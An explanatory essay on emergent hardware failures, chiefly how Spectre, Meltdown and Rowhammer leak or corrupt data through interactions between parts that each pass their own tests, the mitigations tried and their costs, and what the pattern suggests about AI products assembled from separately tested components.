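# Emergent failures in processors and memory, and what they teach about AI systems

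## What are the parts, and what makes a failure emergent?

An emergent failure is a failure of a combination of parts that none of the parts shows when tested alone. Some of the best-documented cases come from computer hardware. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws that let a program read data it should not be able to read. Hill, Masters and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectre and Meltdown Processor Security Vulnerabilities*, put the number of affected processors in the billions. In 2014 another group had published Rowhammer, an effect in which repeatedly accessing one row of memory cells flips bits in nearby rows. Engineers had tested the caches, predictors and memory cells involved, and they worked. Companies now build AI products in much the same way, by combining models, caches, tools and filters that separate teams have tested, so these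 hardware failures are relevant to AI products too.

### Inside the processor

A processor's architecture is its maker's promise to programmers about what each instruction does to memory and to the registers, which hold the handful of values the processor is working on. Hill and colleagues date the modern form of this promise to IBM's System/360 of 1964. Since then, a processor has counted as correct if it produces the right results, however long it takes.

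The microarchitecture is the internal machinery that produces those results quickly. Two chips can share an architecture and differ completely inside, which is why an old program runs on a new laptop. *Meltdown*, the article in which the flaw's discoverers describe it, explains that this machinery holds information of its own, beyond the registers and memory. This extra state depends on what software ran before, and it can change a program's speed but never its results.

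A cache is the simplest example. It is a small, fast memory close to the processor core that keeps copies of recently used data. Cadence, a chip-design software company, reported from a 2018 conference panel that fetching data from main memory takes about 100 nanoseconds. In that time, a core that runs at three billion ticks a second and can start four instructions per tick could have started 1,200 instructions. If the data is already in the nearest cache (a hit), the core gets it in about a nanosecond. If the data isn't in any cache (a miss), the core has to wait for main memory. A program with a precise enough clock can tell a hit from a miss by timing the fetch.

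Caches don't help when the core hasn't yet determined which instruction comes next. Programs are full of branches, where the next step depends on a value. For example, a program might open a file if the password matches and refuse otherwise. The core may still be waiting for that value from main memory, so a branch predictor, a circuit that records how earlier branches went, predicts the outcome, and the core continues down that path. This is called speculative execution. The core keeps the results if the prediction was right; otherwise it discards them and restarts on the correct path. Cores also run instructions out of order, starting each one as soon as its inputs are ready. Hill and colleagues give the example of Intel's Skylake processors, which can have up to 224 instructions under way at once. They doubt that anyone could sell a fast processor without speculation.

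Many programs can share one machine without trusting one another because the kernel, the central part of the operating system, keeps them apart. It gives each program its own address space, a private numbering of memory, using translation tables that also record who may read or change each block. A "supervisor bit" in the hardware is on while kernel code runs and off while a user program runs, and the kernel's own memory is accessible only while the bit is on. The *Meltdown* article explains that, for speed, operating systems kept the kernel's memory listed in every program's address space and relied on the permission check to keep programs out.

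### A bit as a leaking charge

Main memory is nearly always DRAM, dynamic random access memory. Each cell holds one bit as electric charge in a capacitor, behind a transistor that acts as a gate. The cells form a grid, and the memory controller opens a whole row at a time. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) describes how a shared wire turns on every transistor in the row, the capacitors connect to the column wires, and amplifiers on those wires capture the values. The controller closes the row before it opens another in the same bank. Opening a row makes its cells share their charge, which the chip then has to restore, so a read involves a lot of electrical activity even though it changes nothing at the architectural level.

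The charge also leaks away by itself. *ColumnDisturb* (Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a cell can reliably hold its bit for anywhere from milliseconds to many hours, depending on the cell. So the controller has to refresh every row often enough for the leakiest cells, typically every 64 milliseconds at temperatures up to 85 °C (*PuDHammer*, 2025).

### Defects, faults and emergent failures

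A part has a plain defect when it departs from its own specification, as when an adder returns the wrong sum for one pair of numbers. A thorough enough test of the adder alone would catch this. In a manufacturing fault, the design is right but one copy came out wrong, perhaps because of a speck of dust. Makers find most of these faults by testing each chip before sale. Neither kind of test finds an emergent failure, because every part passes both.

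Hill and colleagues recount a small example from the 1970s. The TENEX operating system checked passwords one character at a time and stopped at the first mismatch. It also let a program detect when something accessed a particular page of its memory. Each feature was useful on its own, but together they let an attacker find out how far the comparison had got, and so confirm a password one letter at a time. For a password of eight lower-case letters, this cut the maximum number of guesses from about 209 billion to 208.

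Other writers define emergence by surprise. Mogul's *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour that people cannot easily predict from the components. Whether a failure is emergent then depends on how much the people predicting it know. In the slides *Emergent Misbehavior*, the computer scientist John Rushby suggested that such failures are probably just unexpected rather than emergent, but allowed that it may help to treat them as different in kind in complicated enough systems. Defining emergence by tests of the parts avoids most of this dispute, and allows a failure to be emergent even if somebody predicted it.

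Whether a failure is emergent depends on what counts as a part, and Rowhammer is a hard case. If the whole memory chip is one part, Rowhammer is a defect, because the chip fails to keep what software stored in it. Dullien classifies it as a hardware fault in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017). But if each row is a part, Rowhammer is emergent, because a row keeps its data when left alone and loses it only when activity in another row disturbs its charge. The most workable rule is to count as a part whatever the designers specified and tested as a unit, though Rowhammer is still a borderline case under that rule.

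It is not a manufacturing fault, however. Yüksel and colleagues tested 220 chips for a related disturbance that travels along columns instead of between neighbouring rows. They found it in chips from all three major makers, which a stray defect such as a speck of dust would not explain. It was worse in newer, denser chips. Only one module showed it within the normal refresh period, so for now refreshing hides most of it.

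### Why testers cannot just test the combinations

Testing the parts together as well as alone is difficult because there are so many combinations. Among *n* parts there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples, so 30 parts have 435 pairs, 4,060 triples, and more than a billion groups of two or more. Each part can also usually be in more than one condition. If each of the 30 had just ten settings, covering them all would take 300 tests for the parts alone, 43,500 for the pairs, and about four million for the triples. Real parts have far more than ten settings, and the order and timing of events matter too.

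These figures overstate the job in one respect, because many parts of a machine never affect one another and engineers can skip those combinations. *SoK* (Abarajithan, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 52 automatic hardware testers, describes the test plan for an access-control block in OpenTitan, a widely used security chip design. The plan tracks combinations of address range, permission and decision, because tracking each separately would miss their interactions, and it leaves out the combinations that don't matter. But someone has to judge which ones those are, and engineers who believe that two parts cannot affect each other in any way that matters won't test them together.

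### What the layers promise each other

That belief usually comes from the way engineers divide the work. Nobody can understand a whole computer at once, so they build it in layers. The memory maker promises that a stored bit will stay put if the controller refreshes it on time. The processor's designers rely on that and promise that the processor will behave as the architecture specifies. The kernel's programmers rely on the architecture, including the supervisor bit, and promise that each program will have its own memory. Each team tests whether it has kept its own promise and assumes that the neighbouring teams have kept theirs.

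None of these promises covers time, so a program that takes twice as long is equally correct. They also don't cover all leftover state. Discarded speculative work must not change registers or memory, but the architecture has no rule about what it may leave in a cache. Electrical disturbance isn't covered either, because the promise about a read concerns the value returned, not the effect on adjacent memory rows. A leak through one of these gaps breaks no promise about results, and no team's tests fail. According to Hill and colleagues, processor designers mistakenly treated speculation as a "black box" that an attacker's code could not observe.

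Jacob, Casey and Melaragno (2025), in *Cybersecurity Architecture*, attribute the gap to hardware and software engineers historically being separate groups who don't talk to each other and whose students learn little of the other's field. They also dispute the usual diagnosis of Meltdown. They argue that the root cause is the decision, made for convenience, to let user programs name kernel addresses, and that speculation is secondary. Removing that ability would prevent this leak, but so would making the core wait for the permission check, as Hill and colleagues note. The leak needs both design choices, and the search for a single root cause of such a failure can go on indefinitely.

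### Normal accidents and weird machines

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of accidents that no single part explains. It grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* summarises it. Perrow's theory uses two properties, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts interact in ways the designers did not foresee, as they may in a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another. A tightly coupled system has little slack, so trouble spreads before anyone can step in. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since somebody can stand in for an absent teacher. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident, however hard people try to prevent one. Four things failed at Three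 Mile Island. Three had failed before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four on its own.

A processor plausibly has both properties, because many units share the same caches and predictors, and events follow each other within a nanosecond. Perrow's account doesn't fit perfectly, though, because in it something always breaks, even if it is small. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) points out that accidents also happen when working parts interact unsafely, which describes the processor flaws better. The paper also rejects Perrow's pessimism, arguing that he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, when designers can also simplify a system, decouple its parts or remove the hazard.

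Perrow held that system accidents are rare because everything has to come together in just the right way, but an attacker can arrange those conditions deliberately. In *Exploit Programming*, the security researchers Bratus, Locasto and colleagues (2011) call what such an attacker finds a "weird machine", an unplanned computer inside the system that runs the attacker's crafted inputs as its program. A working attack is then a kind of proof that the system can perform a computation its builders thought impossible. Bratus and colleagues trace weird machines to bugs, but also to composition and interactions between layers, and they treat trustworthiness as a property of the composed system.

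Dullien made the idea exact. The designer intends a machine with a definite set of states. The real computer that runs the program has many more, which fall into three groups. Sane states each represent an intended state. Transitory states occur on the way from one intended state to the next, and always lead to that next state before any output, whatever further input arrives. All other states are weird states, and the weird machine is what results when the program's normal operations act on them.

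Dullien then compared two versions of a small program that stores secrets under passwords, both implementing the same specification, and assumed that an attacker could flip any one bit in the program's main storage. When the program kept its entries in a plain array, the flip gave the attacker nothing that 10,000 extra ordinary requests could not, but when it used linked lists for efficiency, the attacker could obtain the secret.

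Under this scheme, discarded speculation looks like a harmless transitory state as long as nothing observable happens along the way, but a change in timing is observable. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, applies the weird-machine view to processors along these lines and counts more than 50 families of emergent behaviour in modern designs. It also points out that advanced exploits mainly reuse mechanisms that are working as designed, so correcting one programmer's error closes only one of many ways in.

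### How people look for such failures

In red-teaming, people or models acting for them deliberately try to make a system fail. The closest method in Abarajithan and colleagues' survey is directed adversarial testing, which starts from a description of what an attacker could do and which protections must hold. Fuzzing automatically runs a system on large numbers of generated inputs and checks each result for signs of failure. It began in 1990 with random input to UNIX utilities, and modern fuzzers use the results of earlier runs to choose the next inputs. Formal modelling means describing a system mathematically and proving a property of the description or finding a counterexample. Abarajithan and colleagues report that formal verification is regarded as a gold standard in hardware but does not scale to designs as complex as large processors.

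Each method needs an oracle, a check that decides whether a test result counts as a failure. In a proof, the stated property is the oracle. A software crash is easy to recognize as a failure, but faulty hardware rarely crashes a simulation, so engineers have to define in advance every class of failure they hope to find. As Abarajithan and colleagues put it, "[a]nything not checked remains invisible". One common oracle compares the processor under test with a reference model of its architecture. This catches a wrong sum at once, but it can miss a secret that discarded work left in a cache, because the registers and memory still match the model.

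## How did speculation and caching combine to leak secrets?

Meltdown and Spectre both get a processor to compute with a secret and discard the result, but the discarded work leaves a trace of the secret in the cache. Flaws of this kind are called transient execution flaws. The attacker times later fetches and infers the secret from the delays, without ever receiving it directly. The cache serves as a side channel, an unintended route by which information escapes.

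### A one-bit leak

An example with one secret bit and two cache lines shows the principle. (A cache line is the block, typically 64 or 128 bytes, in which a cache stores data.) Call the lines A and B, and suppose neither is in the cache at first. With the delays given earlier, a hit takes 1 nanosecond and a miss takes 100. The core runs ahead and fetches line A if the secret bit is 0, or line B if it is 1. It then detects that it should not have run that fetch, so it restores its registers and discards the result, but it leaves the line in the cache.

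A program now times a fetch of each line:

| Secret bit | Registers and memory after the rollback | Time to fetch A | Time to fetch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | as if nothing had happened | 1 ns | 100 ns |
| 1 | as if nothing had happened | 100 ns | 1 ns |

If *s* is the secret bit, fetching A takes 1 + 99*s* nanoseconds and fetching B takes 100 − 99*s*. The second column is the same in both rows, but the two fetch times differ by 99 nanoseconds, so even a clock that is off by 30 nanoseconds on each reading is accurate enough to reveal *s*.

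Meltdown's discoverers checked that real processors behave like this before they tried to read any secrets. The *Meltdown* article describes a program in which one instruction always caused an error and the next would have read a particular page of memory. The error stopped the program before it officially reached the second instruction. When the researchers timed reads from all the candidate pages, they found that only that page was in the cache.

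### Meltdown: a permission check that takes effect late

A Meltdown attack begins when a program tries to read a byte of kernel memory without permission. The core fetches the byte early and, because it works out of order, starts the instructions that follow as soon as the byte arrives. One of these uses the byte to select which line of the program's own memory to fetch, much as the secret bit selected between A and B.

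The processor does check permission. Hill and colleagues explain that vulnerable processors mark the illegal read as an error, but don't act on the mark until the read "retires", which is when its turn comes in program order and its result would become final. The processor waits because a wrong prediction may have led the core to the read, in which case the read isn't part of the program's actual execution and there is no error to report.

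When the read retires, the core raises the error and discards the read and everything after it, so no register that the program can inspect holds the byte. But the line that the byte selected is still in the cache, and the program can identify that line.

The attack works only if the instructions that depend on the byte run before the error stops them, which is most likely when the secret is already close to the core. On one Intel desktop processor with the secret in the nearest cache, Meltdown's discoverers read 552 KiB per second (a KiB is 1,024 bytes) and got about one byte in 11,000 wrong. On another, the rate fell from 516 to 12 KiB per second when the secret was only in the outermost cache. From main memory, they read less than 10 bytes per second on most systems until they refined the technique and reached 3.2 KiB per second.

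At that last speed a gigabyte takes nearly four days, so it helps to know where to look. In one demonstration the researchers located and read the key that VeraCrypt, a disk-encryption program, kept in memory. They could reach another program's data because the kernel's part of the address space usually includes a map of the machine's physical memory. As *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) points out, a program that can read all kernel memory can therefore read nearly everything else. Windows doesn't map all physical memory this way, but the researchers could still reach most of it. They also read data across containers, the lightweight partitions that cheaper hosting companies use to separate customers, because all the containers on a machine share one kernel.

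Whether a processor leaks depends on the details of its design. The *Meltdown* article lists most Intel and VIA processors, all of IBM's Power line, several IBM mainframe processors, Arm's Cortex-A75, and some cores by Apple and Samsung. AMD's processors are not on the list. In a test on a Samsung Galaxy S7 phone, whose main chip combines two kinds of core, the attack worked on the cores Samsung had designed but failed on the Arm Cortex-A53 cores.

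### Spectre: a check that the processor predicts wrongly

Spectre works without an illegal read. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) starts from the bounds check, a common programming precaution in which a program checks that a requested position is on a list before reading the entry there. Suppose an outsider supplies the position, and the list's length has not yet arrived from main memory. The core cannot finish the comparison yet. Earlier requests were all valid, so the branch predictor predicts that this one is too, and the core carries on.

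If the position is far beyond the end of the list, the core reads an unrelated part of the program's memory, which may hold a secret. A later instruction uses that value to choose what to fetch next. When the length arrives, the comparison shows that the prediction was wrong, and the core restores its registers to their state at the time of the prediction, but the cache line it fetched using that value stays in the cache.

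In this case, the programmer wrote the check correctly and the processor evaluated it correctly, but too late to prevent the leak. The victim program did the reading itself, from memory it was allowed to read. Kocher and colleagues compare this to older attacks that string together pieces of a program's existing code. Unlike those attacks, Spectre does not need a bug in the victim program.

A second version of Spectre uses a different kind of prediction. When a branch can lead to many destinations, the core predicts which one from a record of recent jumps. Programs that share a core may share that record, so one program's history can affect another's predictions. An attacker can use this to make the victim briefly run some of its own code that it would never run at that point. Hill and colleagues trace the problem partly to how processors store the record. Its entries aren't labeled with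 the program they came from, and many designs compare only part of each address, so the processor can confuse different branches.

Kocher and colleagues confirmed Spectre on three generations of Intel processors, on AMD's Ryzen, and on Arm-based phone chips from Samsung and Qualcomm. Their unoptimised demonstration read about 10 kilobytes per second on a Surface Pro 3 tablet. They also wrote a version in JavaScript, the language of web pages, that read private memory from the Chrome browser running it. Chrome's makers had made its clock less precise to discourage timing attacks, but the researchers used another browser feature to build a timer that was precise enough. Hill and colleagues say this kind of attack could read 500 kilobytes per second.

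The attack is mainly dangerous when the attacker can run code on the victim's processor, and it must be tailored to the victim's software. It reveals data without altering it.

### Why one is easier to remove than the other

A processor can prevent Meltdown by checking permission before it passes a value to later instructions, and it can still predict branches and run instructions out of order. This change does not stop Spectre, which Kocher and colleagues note still works on a processor that never lets user instructions access kernel memory. Spectre arises from prediction itself, because any processor that acts on predictions will sometimes act on a wrong one, and if the wrong path handles a secret, the secret can affect something an attacker can measure.

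Hiding the cache changes would not stop the leaks either. Kocher and colleagues considered a processor that keeps speculative fetches in a separate buffer until it has confirmed the prediction. A secret could still affect how long the speculative work takes, which could in turn affect memory bus traffic or when an arithmetic unit becomes free. The researchers had not built attacks that used these routes, because the cache was enough on every processor they tested, but they concluded that almost any observable effect of speculative work could leak secrets.

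### Did every part keep its promise?

The table shows what each part's designers promised, whether the part worked as promised, and how it contributed to the leak.

| Part | Promise | Kept? | Contribution to the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch predictor | Usually predict the next step correctly; a wrong prediction costs time but never changes a result | Yes | In Spectre, sent the core down a path that the program's own check forbids; Meltdown can do without it |
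| Out-of-order engine | Start work early, make results official in program order, and cancel whatever should not have run | Yes, for registers and memory | Ran the instructions that turned the secret into a choice of cache line |
| Permission check | Stop user programs from reading kernel memory | Disputed | In Meltdown, took effect only after later instructions had used the forbidden value |
| Cache | Return the correct data, and return it faster after recent use | Yes | Kept the selected line after the rollback |
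| Timer | Measure elapsed time precisely | Yes | Let the attacker tell a cached line from an uncached one |

The claim that every part worked as specified holds up well for Spectre. Hill (2019), in *Micro-architectural & Architectural Implications of Meltdown & Spectre*, asked what to do about a computer that fully meets its architectural specification but still leaks protected information through timing. Kocher and colleagues argue that specifications have to change to state what a processor may and may not reveal, and that makers then have to build processors that comply.

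The permission check is the weak point in the claim. When the flaws became public in January 2018, Intel said that the affected devices were "operating as designed". It also said it was incorrect to report that the exploits came from a "bug" or a "flaw" and were unique to Intel products. That statement is ambiguous, because it would be true even if the reports were wrong only about uniqueness. *Kernel Isolation* (Gruss, Hansen and Gregg, 2018) calls Meltdown a hardware bug. Gruss belonged to the team that found it, and Hansen worked at Intel.

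The best evidence for calling it a bug comes from AMD. Gruss and colleagues report that AMD's processors also delay the permission check, but don't let later instructions continue with the forbidden data. Meltdown's discoverers saw the same thing in their tests. On the AMD and Arm processors that resisted the attack, instructions after an illegal read still ran and left traces in the cache, but the researchers couldn't get the secret. So a late check is harmless unless the designers also let the processor pass the forbidden value to later instructions before the check is done. AMD built processors for the same family of software without allowing this.

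But the decision was common. Kocher and colleagues described the weakness as specific to Intel in January 2018, but by 2020 the *Meltdown* article listed affected cores from five other makers. These companies probably shared the "black box" assumption about speculation, since they are unlikely to have all made the same careless mistake. AMD's processors did not avoid every leak of this kind either. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018) reports a Meltdown-type leak that bypasses a different hardware check, on array bounds, in both AMD and Intel processors.

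Much of the disagreement comes from two readings of the promise that user programs cannot read kernel memory. Processor makers took it to mean that no such read ever returns a value, and the check ensured that. The kernel's programmers also needed it to mean that user programs cannot learn what the memory contains, which the check did not ensure. Meltdown still counts as an emergent failure because the check met the makers' specification and passed their tests, and the leak appears only once a cache and a clock are involved. But it is a less pure case than Spectre. An engineer who followed the forbidden value through a vulnerable core could have pointed to the exact place where it should have stopped, whereas Spectre has no such place because the victim program is allowed to read the value.

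### The same pattern in other buffers

Later researchers found other parts of the processor where canceled work also leaves a trace. Foreshadow, disclosed in 2018 and aimed at Intel's protected enclaves, is close to Meltdown. According to Gruss and colleagues, the core again runs ahead of an unreliable permission check, but the check involves a different bit in the translation table. The buffer-sampling flaws of 2019 leak data from the small internal buffers that hold values in transit. Behrens (2022), in *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, explains that the processor briefly feeds an instruction the wrong data, left over from an earlier task or belonging to another program on the same core. Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues (2019), in *Fallout*, exploited this in the store buffer, where data waits on its way to memory, and recovered values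 that the kernel had just written.

### The first mitigations and their cost

A mitigation is a change to hardware, firmware or software meant to stop a known flaw from being exploited. The main mitigation for Meltdown existed before the flaw was published. Researchers had designed a Linux modification called KAISER to stop a different side channel that revealed where the kernel was in memory. KAISER removes nearly all of the kernel from each program's address space, leaving only the small part the processor needs to switch into the kernel. The removed addresses have no translation, so a program cannot trick the core into reading them. Linux, Windows and Apple's systems all adopted versions of the idea, which Linux calls kernel page-table isolation. On its Power processors, IBM instead emptied the nearest cache whenever the kernel handed control back to a program, because practical attacks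 usually need the secret to be in that cache.

Isolation slows programs that call the kernel often, because the machine has to change address spaces on every call, and each change can wipe out the stored address translations that keep the core fast. Gruss and colleagues found effects ranging from a 5% gain to an 800% slowdown. The 800% figure came from a test that made more than ten million kernel calls per second on each processor, a rate no real application is likely to approach. At Netflix, database services made the most calls, around 50,000 per second, and a benchmark slowed by 2.6% at that rate. The slowdown fell to 1.1% on processors that can keep translations for several address spaces at once. With larger memory pages as well, the benchmark ran faster than it had before isolation at any realistic rate of calls.

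Spectre had no comparable single fix. For the bounds-check version, programmers first added an instruction that makes the core wait for the result of the check. Intel had not guaranteed in its manual that this instruction would stop speculation, but after reading a draft of Kocher and colleagues' paper, its engineers told them they would revise the definition so that it did. Waiting after every branch would slow programs severely, and protecting only the security-critical routines isn't enough, because an attacker can use any other code in the same program. Hill and colleagues describe a shift to a faster method, which forces the requested position to fall within the list even when the core has mispredicted the check. Programmers still have to find the places that need it, and the vulnerable steps can be far apart in the code. Some Linux developers used a scanning tool to search for these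 places.

To counter the version of the attack that misleads the predictor about where a branch leads, processor makers issued updates that let the operating system restrict the predictor or clear its records. These updates could noticeably slow some applications. A software alternative, the "retpoline", rewrites the risky branches as function returns, which processors normally predict with separate circuitry. Kocher and colleagues had advised treating all such software and firmware measures as stopgaps.

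Behrens later measured how much the mitigations slowed successive generations of processors. On a benchmark that makes heavy use of the Linux kernel, the slowdown fell from over 30% to under 3%, mostly because newer processors have hardware fixes for Meltdown and several related flaws and can skip the slower software mitigations. On a JavaScript benchmark in the Firefox browser, the slowdown stayed at roughly 20%. The mitigations responsible for it guard against attacks to which even the newest processors in the study were still vulnerable.

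## How did reading memory come to change neighbouring memory?

Unlike Spectre and Meltdown, Rowhammer alters data, and a program can cause it just by reading its own memory. To read a bit, the memory controller opens the bit's row by raising the voltage on the wordline, the shared wire along the row, and later closes the row by lowering the voltage. When a program makes the controller open and close one row repeatedly, some cells in the adjacent rows lose charge faster than normal.

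The refresh every 64 milliseconds should restore a cell's charge before this leakage flips its bit. But a controller can open the same row about once every 50 nanoseconds, or more than a million times between two refreshes. In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) tested three sensitive memory modules and found that as few as about 139,000 openings could flip a bit. A refresh after the flip doesn't correct it, because refreshing restores whatever value the cell now holds.

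The researchers could not see inside the chips, so they could only suggest why neighbouring cells leak. A voltage change on one wordline may induce a small voltage on the next, which partly opens that row's transistors for a moment and lets charge out. Faint conductive bridges between cells, or energetic electrons that stray into the next row, could have a similar effect. At least one major memory maker confirmed all three as possible causes. The flips clearly came from lost charge. Some cells store a 1 as a charged capacitor and others as a discharged one, and nearly every flip went in the direction that draining the capacitor would produce.

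### A test rig built for another purpose

Onur Mutlu's group at Carnegie Mellon University came to Rowhammer while investigating what goes wrong as memory cells shrink, he recalls in *Retrospective* (Mutlu, 2023). In 2011 and 2012, the group built a test rig to measure how long cells keep their data. The researchers already knew that reading flash memory disturbs nearby cells, and they wondered how common this was in DRAM. Mutlu and three students finished calibrating the rig during a summer at Intel in 2012.

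The rig used FPGAs, chips whose circuitry engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. An ordinary computer suits this work poorly because its caches handle many of the reads and its controller scrambles data on the way to memory. On the rig, the researchers controlled when each command reached the module and knew what every cell should contain. They filled a module with known data, opened its rows repeatedly, and read everything back. Because nothing had written to the module in between, any changed bit was an error.

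Kim and colleagues tested 129 modules, the small circuit boards of memory chips that plug into a computer. The modules came from three major makers and dated from 2008 to 2014. The researchers found errors in 110 of them, the earliest from 2010, and in every module from 2012 and 2013. The worst had about ten million flipped bits in two gigabytes. Each maker's modules began to fail at a fairly definite date, which coincided with a new version of its chips. After each jump in errors, the count tended to fall gradually, perhaps because makers were adjusting a new manufacturing process.

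The group also reproduced the effect on ordinary Intel and AMD processors, with a program that needed no special privileges and only read from memory. According to Mutlu, one conference rejected the group's paper in 2013, and two of the six reviewers at the conference that accepted it voted against it.

### Where the assumptions met

Makers shrink memory cells because fitting more of them on a chip lowers the cost per bit. A smaller cell holds less charge, so a smaller loss can change the bit it stores. It is also closer to its neighbours' wires. These changes need not cause errors if the refresh interval allows for them, but the standard interval is based on how long a cell keeps its charge when nothing disturbs it.

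A manufacturer that had perfectly measured how fast every cell leaks when left alone would still have had almost no idea which cells Rowhammer could flip. In one module, Kim and colleagues identified about 984,000 cells that leaked unusually fast, and Rowhammer flipped only 700 of them. Warming a cell by 10 °C roughly halves the time it keeps its charge, yet warming three modules by 20 °C changed their Rowhammer error counts by about 10% at most.

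Error correction could have caught the flips, but engineers had designed it for rare, random faults. The usual scheme in servers adds 12.5% more memory and can correct one flipped bit in each 64-bit word, or detect two. Of the modules whose flips Kim and colleagues counted by word, the worst had 181,856 words with two flips and 2,266 with three or more, which the scheme can miss altogether. Scattering ten million flips at random over that module's 268 million words would also give about 182,000 words with two, so the number of flips was enough to defeat the scheme without any clustering. Graphics cards have the same weakness. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) describes an attack that gets past their error correction.

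Most consumer machines had no error correction. In *The RowHammer Problem and Other Issues We May Face* (2017), Mutlu contrasted DRAM with flash memory and hard disks. Designers of flash and disk controllers expect the storage to make errors and build the controller to correct them, whereas designers of DRAM controllers assumed that the chips were essentially error-free as long as the controller refreshed them on time. Software depends on that assumption even more heavily, because the kernel keeps programs apart by controlling what they may write, and that protection fails if memory can change without a write.

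### Seven possible mitigations

Kim and colleagues compared seven mitigations. They found serious drawbacks in six:

| Mitigation | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Make better chips | The problem can return with the next, denser generation |
| Correct the errors | Ordinary error correction fails when one word has several flips |
| Refresh every row more often | The worst module needed a refresh nearly eight times as often, which would occupy 11–35% of the memory's time, up from 1.4–4.5% |
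| Have the maker replace vulnerable cells before sale | Finding them all could take days, and a chip may not have enough spares |
| Have the owner find and avoid vulnerable cells | In the worst module, every row had some |
| Count how often each row opens, and refresh the neighbours of busy rows | A counter for every row costs too much, and cheaper approximate counts trigger floods of unnecessary refreshes |

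They preferred the seventh, PARA, which needs no counters. Each time the controller closes a row, it refreshes one of the two neighbours with a small probability *p*, picking either side equally often. Each neighbour therefore has a *p*/2 chance of being refreshed, and the chance that it gets no refresh in *N* openings is (1 − *p*/2)ᴺ. If *p* is 0.001 and it takes 100,000 openings to flip a bit, that chance is about 2 × 10⁻²², which adds up to roughly one in ten trillion over a year of continuous attack. In simulations with *p* five times as high, programs slowed by only 0.2% on average.

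This protection weakens quickly as chips get more sensitive. Mutlu reported that by 2023, about 10,000 openings could be enough to flip a bit. By the same formula, if *p* stayed at 0.001, a neighbour would go without a refresh in about one of every 150 runs of 10,000 openings. The controller would need a *p* about ten times as high to restore the original margin.

PARA also requires the controller to know which rows are physically next to each other, but makers number rows in their own ways and substitute spare rows for faulty ones. Kim and colleagues asked makers to disclose these layouts.

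### What the industry already knew

Memory makers had known about disturbance since the Intel 1103, the first DRAM chip on the market. They responded by isolating cells better and screening finished chips. Kim and colleagues mention a published factory test called "hammer", which writes to each cell a thousand times and checks that nearby cells keep their data. A chip that needs 139,000 openings before it fails would pass easily. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2016) estimated in *RowHammer* that finding every disturbance error could take days or weeks, so a more thorough test was hard to justify commercially.

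The industry also knew about this form of disturbance before the 2014 paper. Intel filed several patent applications on "row hammer" in 2012, some of which proposed counting accesses to rows. The earliest became public while the paper was under review. Standards writers were also preparing for the problem. Seaborn and Dullien (2015) found that a new standard for low-power memory included two protections against the effect, though the name did not appear in it. One let the controller direct the chip to refresh a row's neighbours, and the other specified how many times a row could safely be opened before that refresh.

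So knowledge of the errors was lacking mostly outside the industry. Before 2014, no outsider had measured how common the errors were, and customers had no way to tell which products had them.

### From reliability to security

Kim and colleagues had warned that an attacker might use the flips to take control of a computer, but they left that research to others. Most people were unconvinced. Black Hat's *Exploiting the DRAM Rowhammer Bug to Gain Kernel Privileges* (2015), the abstract of a conference talk, attributes their doubt to the role of chance. They seem to have thought that an attacker couldn't do much with such unpredictable errors.

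When Kim and colleagues repeated their test ten times on three modules, over 70% of the cells that flipped in any test flipped in all ten. Because the errors are this predictable, an attacker can find a suitable cell first and then wait until valuable data is stored there.

In March 2015 Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien, working with Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown security flaws, showed two ways for an ordinary program to gain greater privileges through Rowhammer. One was to flip bits in the translation tables, which are stored in DRAM and record what memory each program may use. A flipped bit in a table can give a program access to memory that the kernel never granted it, even though the processor still checks every access correctly against the table.

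Seaborn and Dullien also tested 29 laptops and saw flips on 15. They cautioned that the sample was too small to represent laptops in general, and that a machine without flips might still be vulnerable. For example, one laptop that had flipped bits in under five minutes seemed to be fixed by a firmware update, until flips appeared after almost 40 minutes. They guessed that the update had raised the refresh rate, which would make the flips harder to cause without preventing them.

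They suggested that vendors had treated Rowhammer only as a reliability problem, and that earlier public discussion might have exposed the security problem sooner. This seems right, though the vendors' mistake was understandable. Reliability engineers ask how often normal use will cause an error. Normal programs rarely open one row enough times between refreshes to cause one, but an attacker can do so on purpose.

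Computer makers responded by raising the refresh rate, the only mitigation they could apply to machines already sold. Apple credited the 2014 study when it announced its update. Intel built a probabilistic defence similar to PARA into some memory controllers.

### Too few counters

For DDR4, the next generation of memory, chip makers built a defence into the memory itself. With target row refresh (TRR), the chip checks for rows that are opened unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. TRR is a version of the counting approach in the table, made practical by tracking only a few rows at a time. Makers advertised some of these chips as free of Rowhammer.

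A bank in the modules that Kim and colleagues tested has about 32,000 rows. If a chip has counters for only a handful, it can't track all the busy rows when there are more of them than counters, and the neighbours of untracked rows can lose data before the next ordinary refresh. Adding counters reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Choosing rows at random helps only if an attacker can't work out how the chip chooses them, and Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes the randomness in existing defences as insufficient.

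Chip makers kept the details of TRR secret, which delayed attackers but also prevented customers from checking the claim that the chips were safe. Researchers eventually used automated search to get past the defence, in projects such as TRRespass (2020) and Blacksmith (2022). Mutlu reports that in another study, the group largely worked out the hidden mechanism in every chip it tested. By then the original error rates were also out of date, because denser chips flipped bits after far fewer row openings than those of 2014.

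### RowPress

In 2023 Mutlu's group described a second kind of disturbance, RowPress, in which keeping a row open for a long time disturbs its neighbours. It can flip a bit with far fewer openings than Rowhammer, which relies on opening and closing the row many times.

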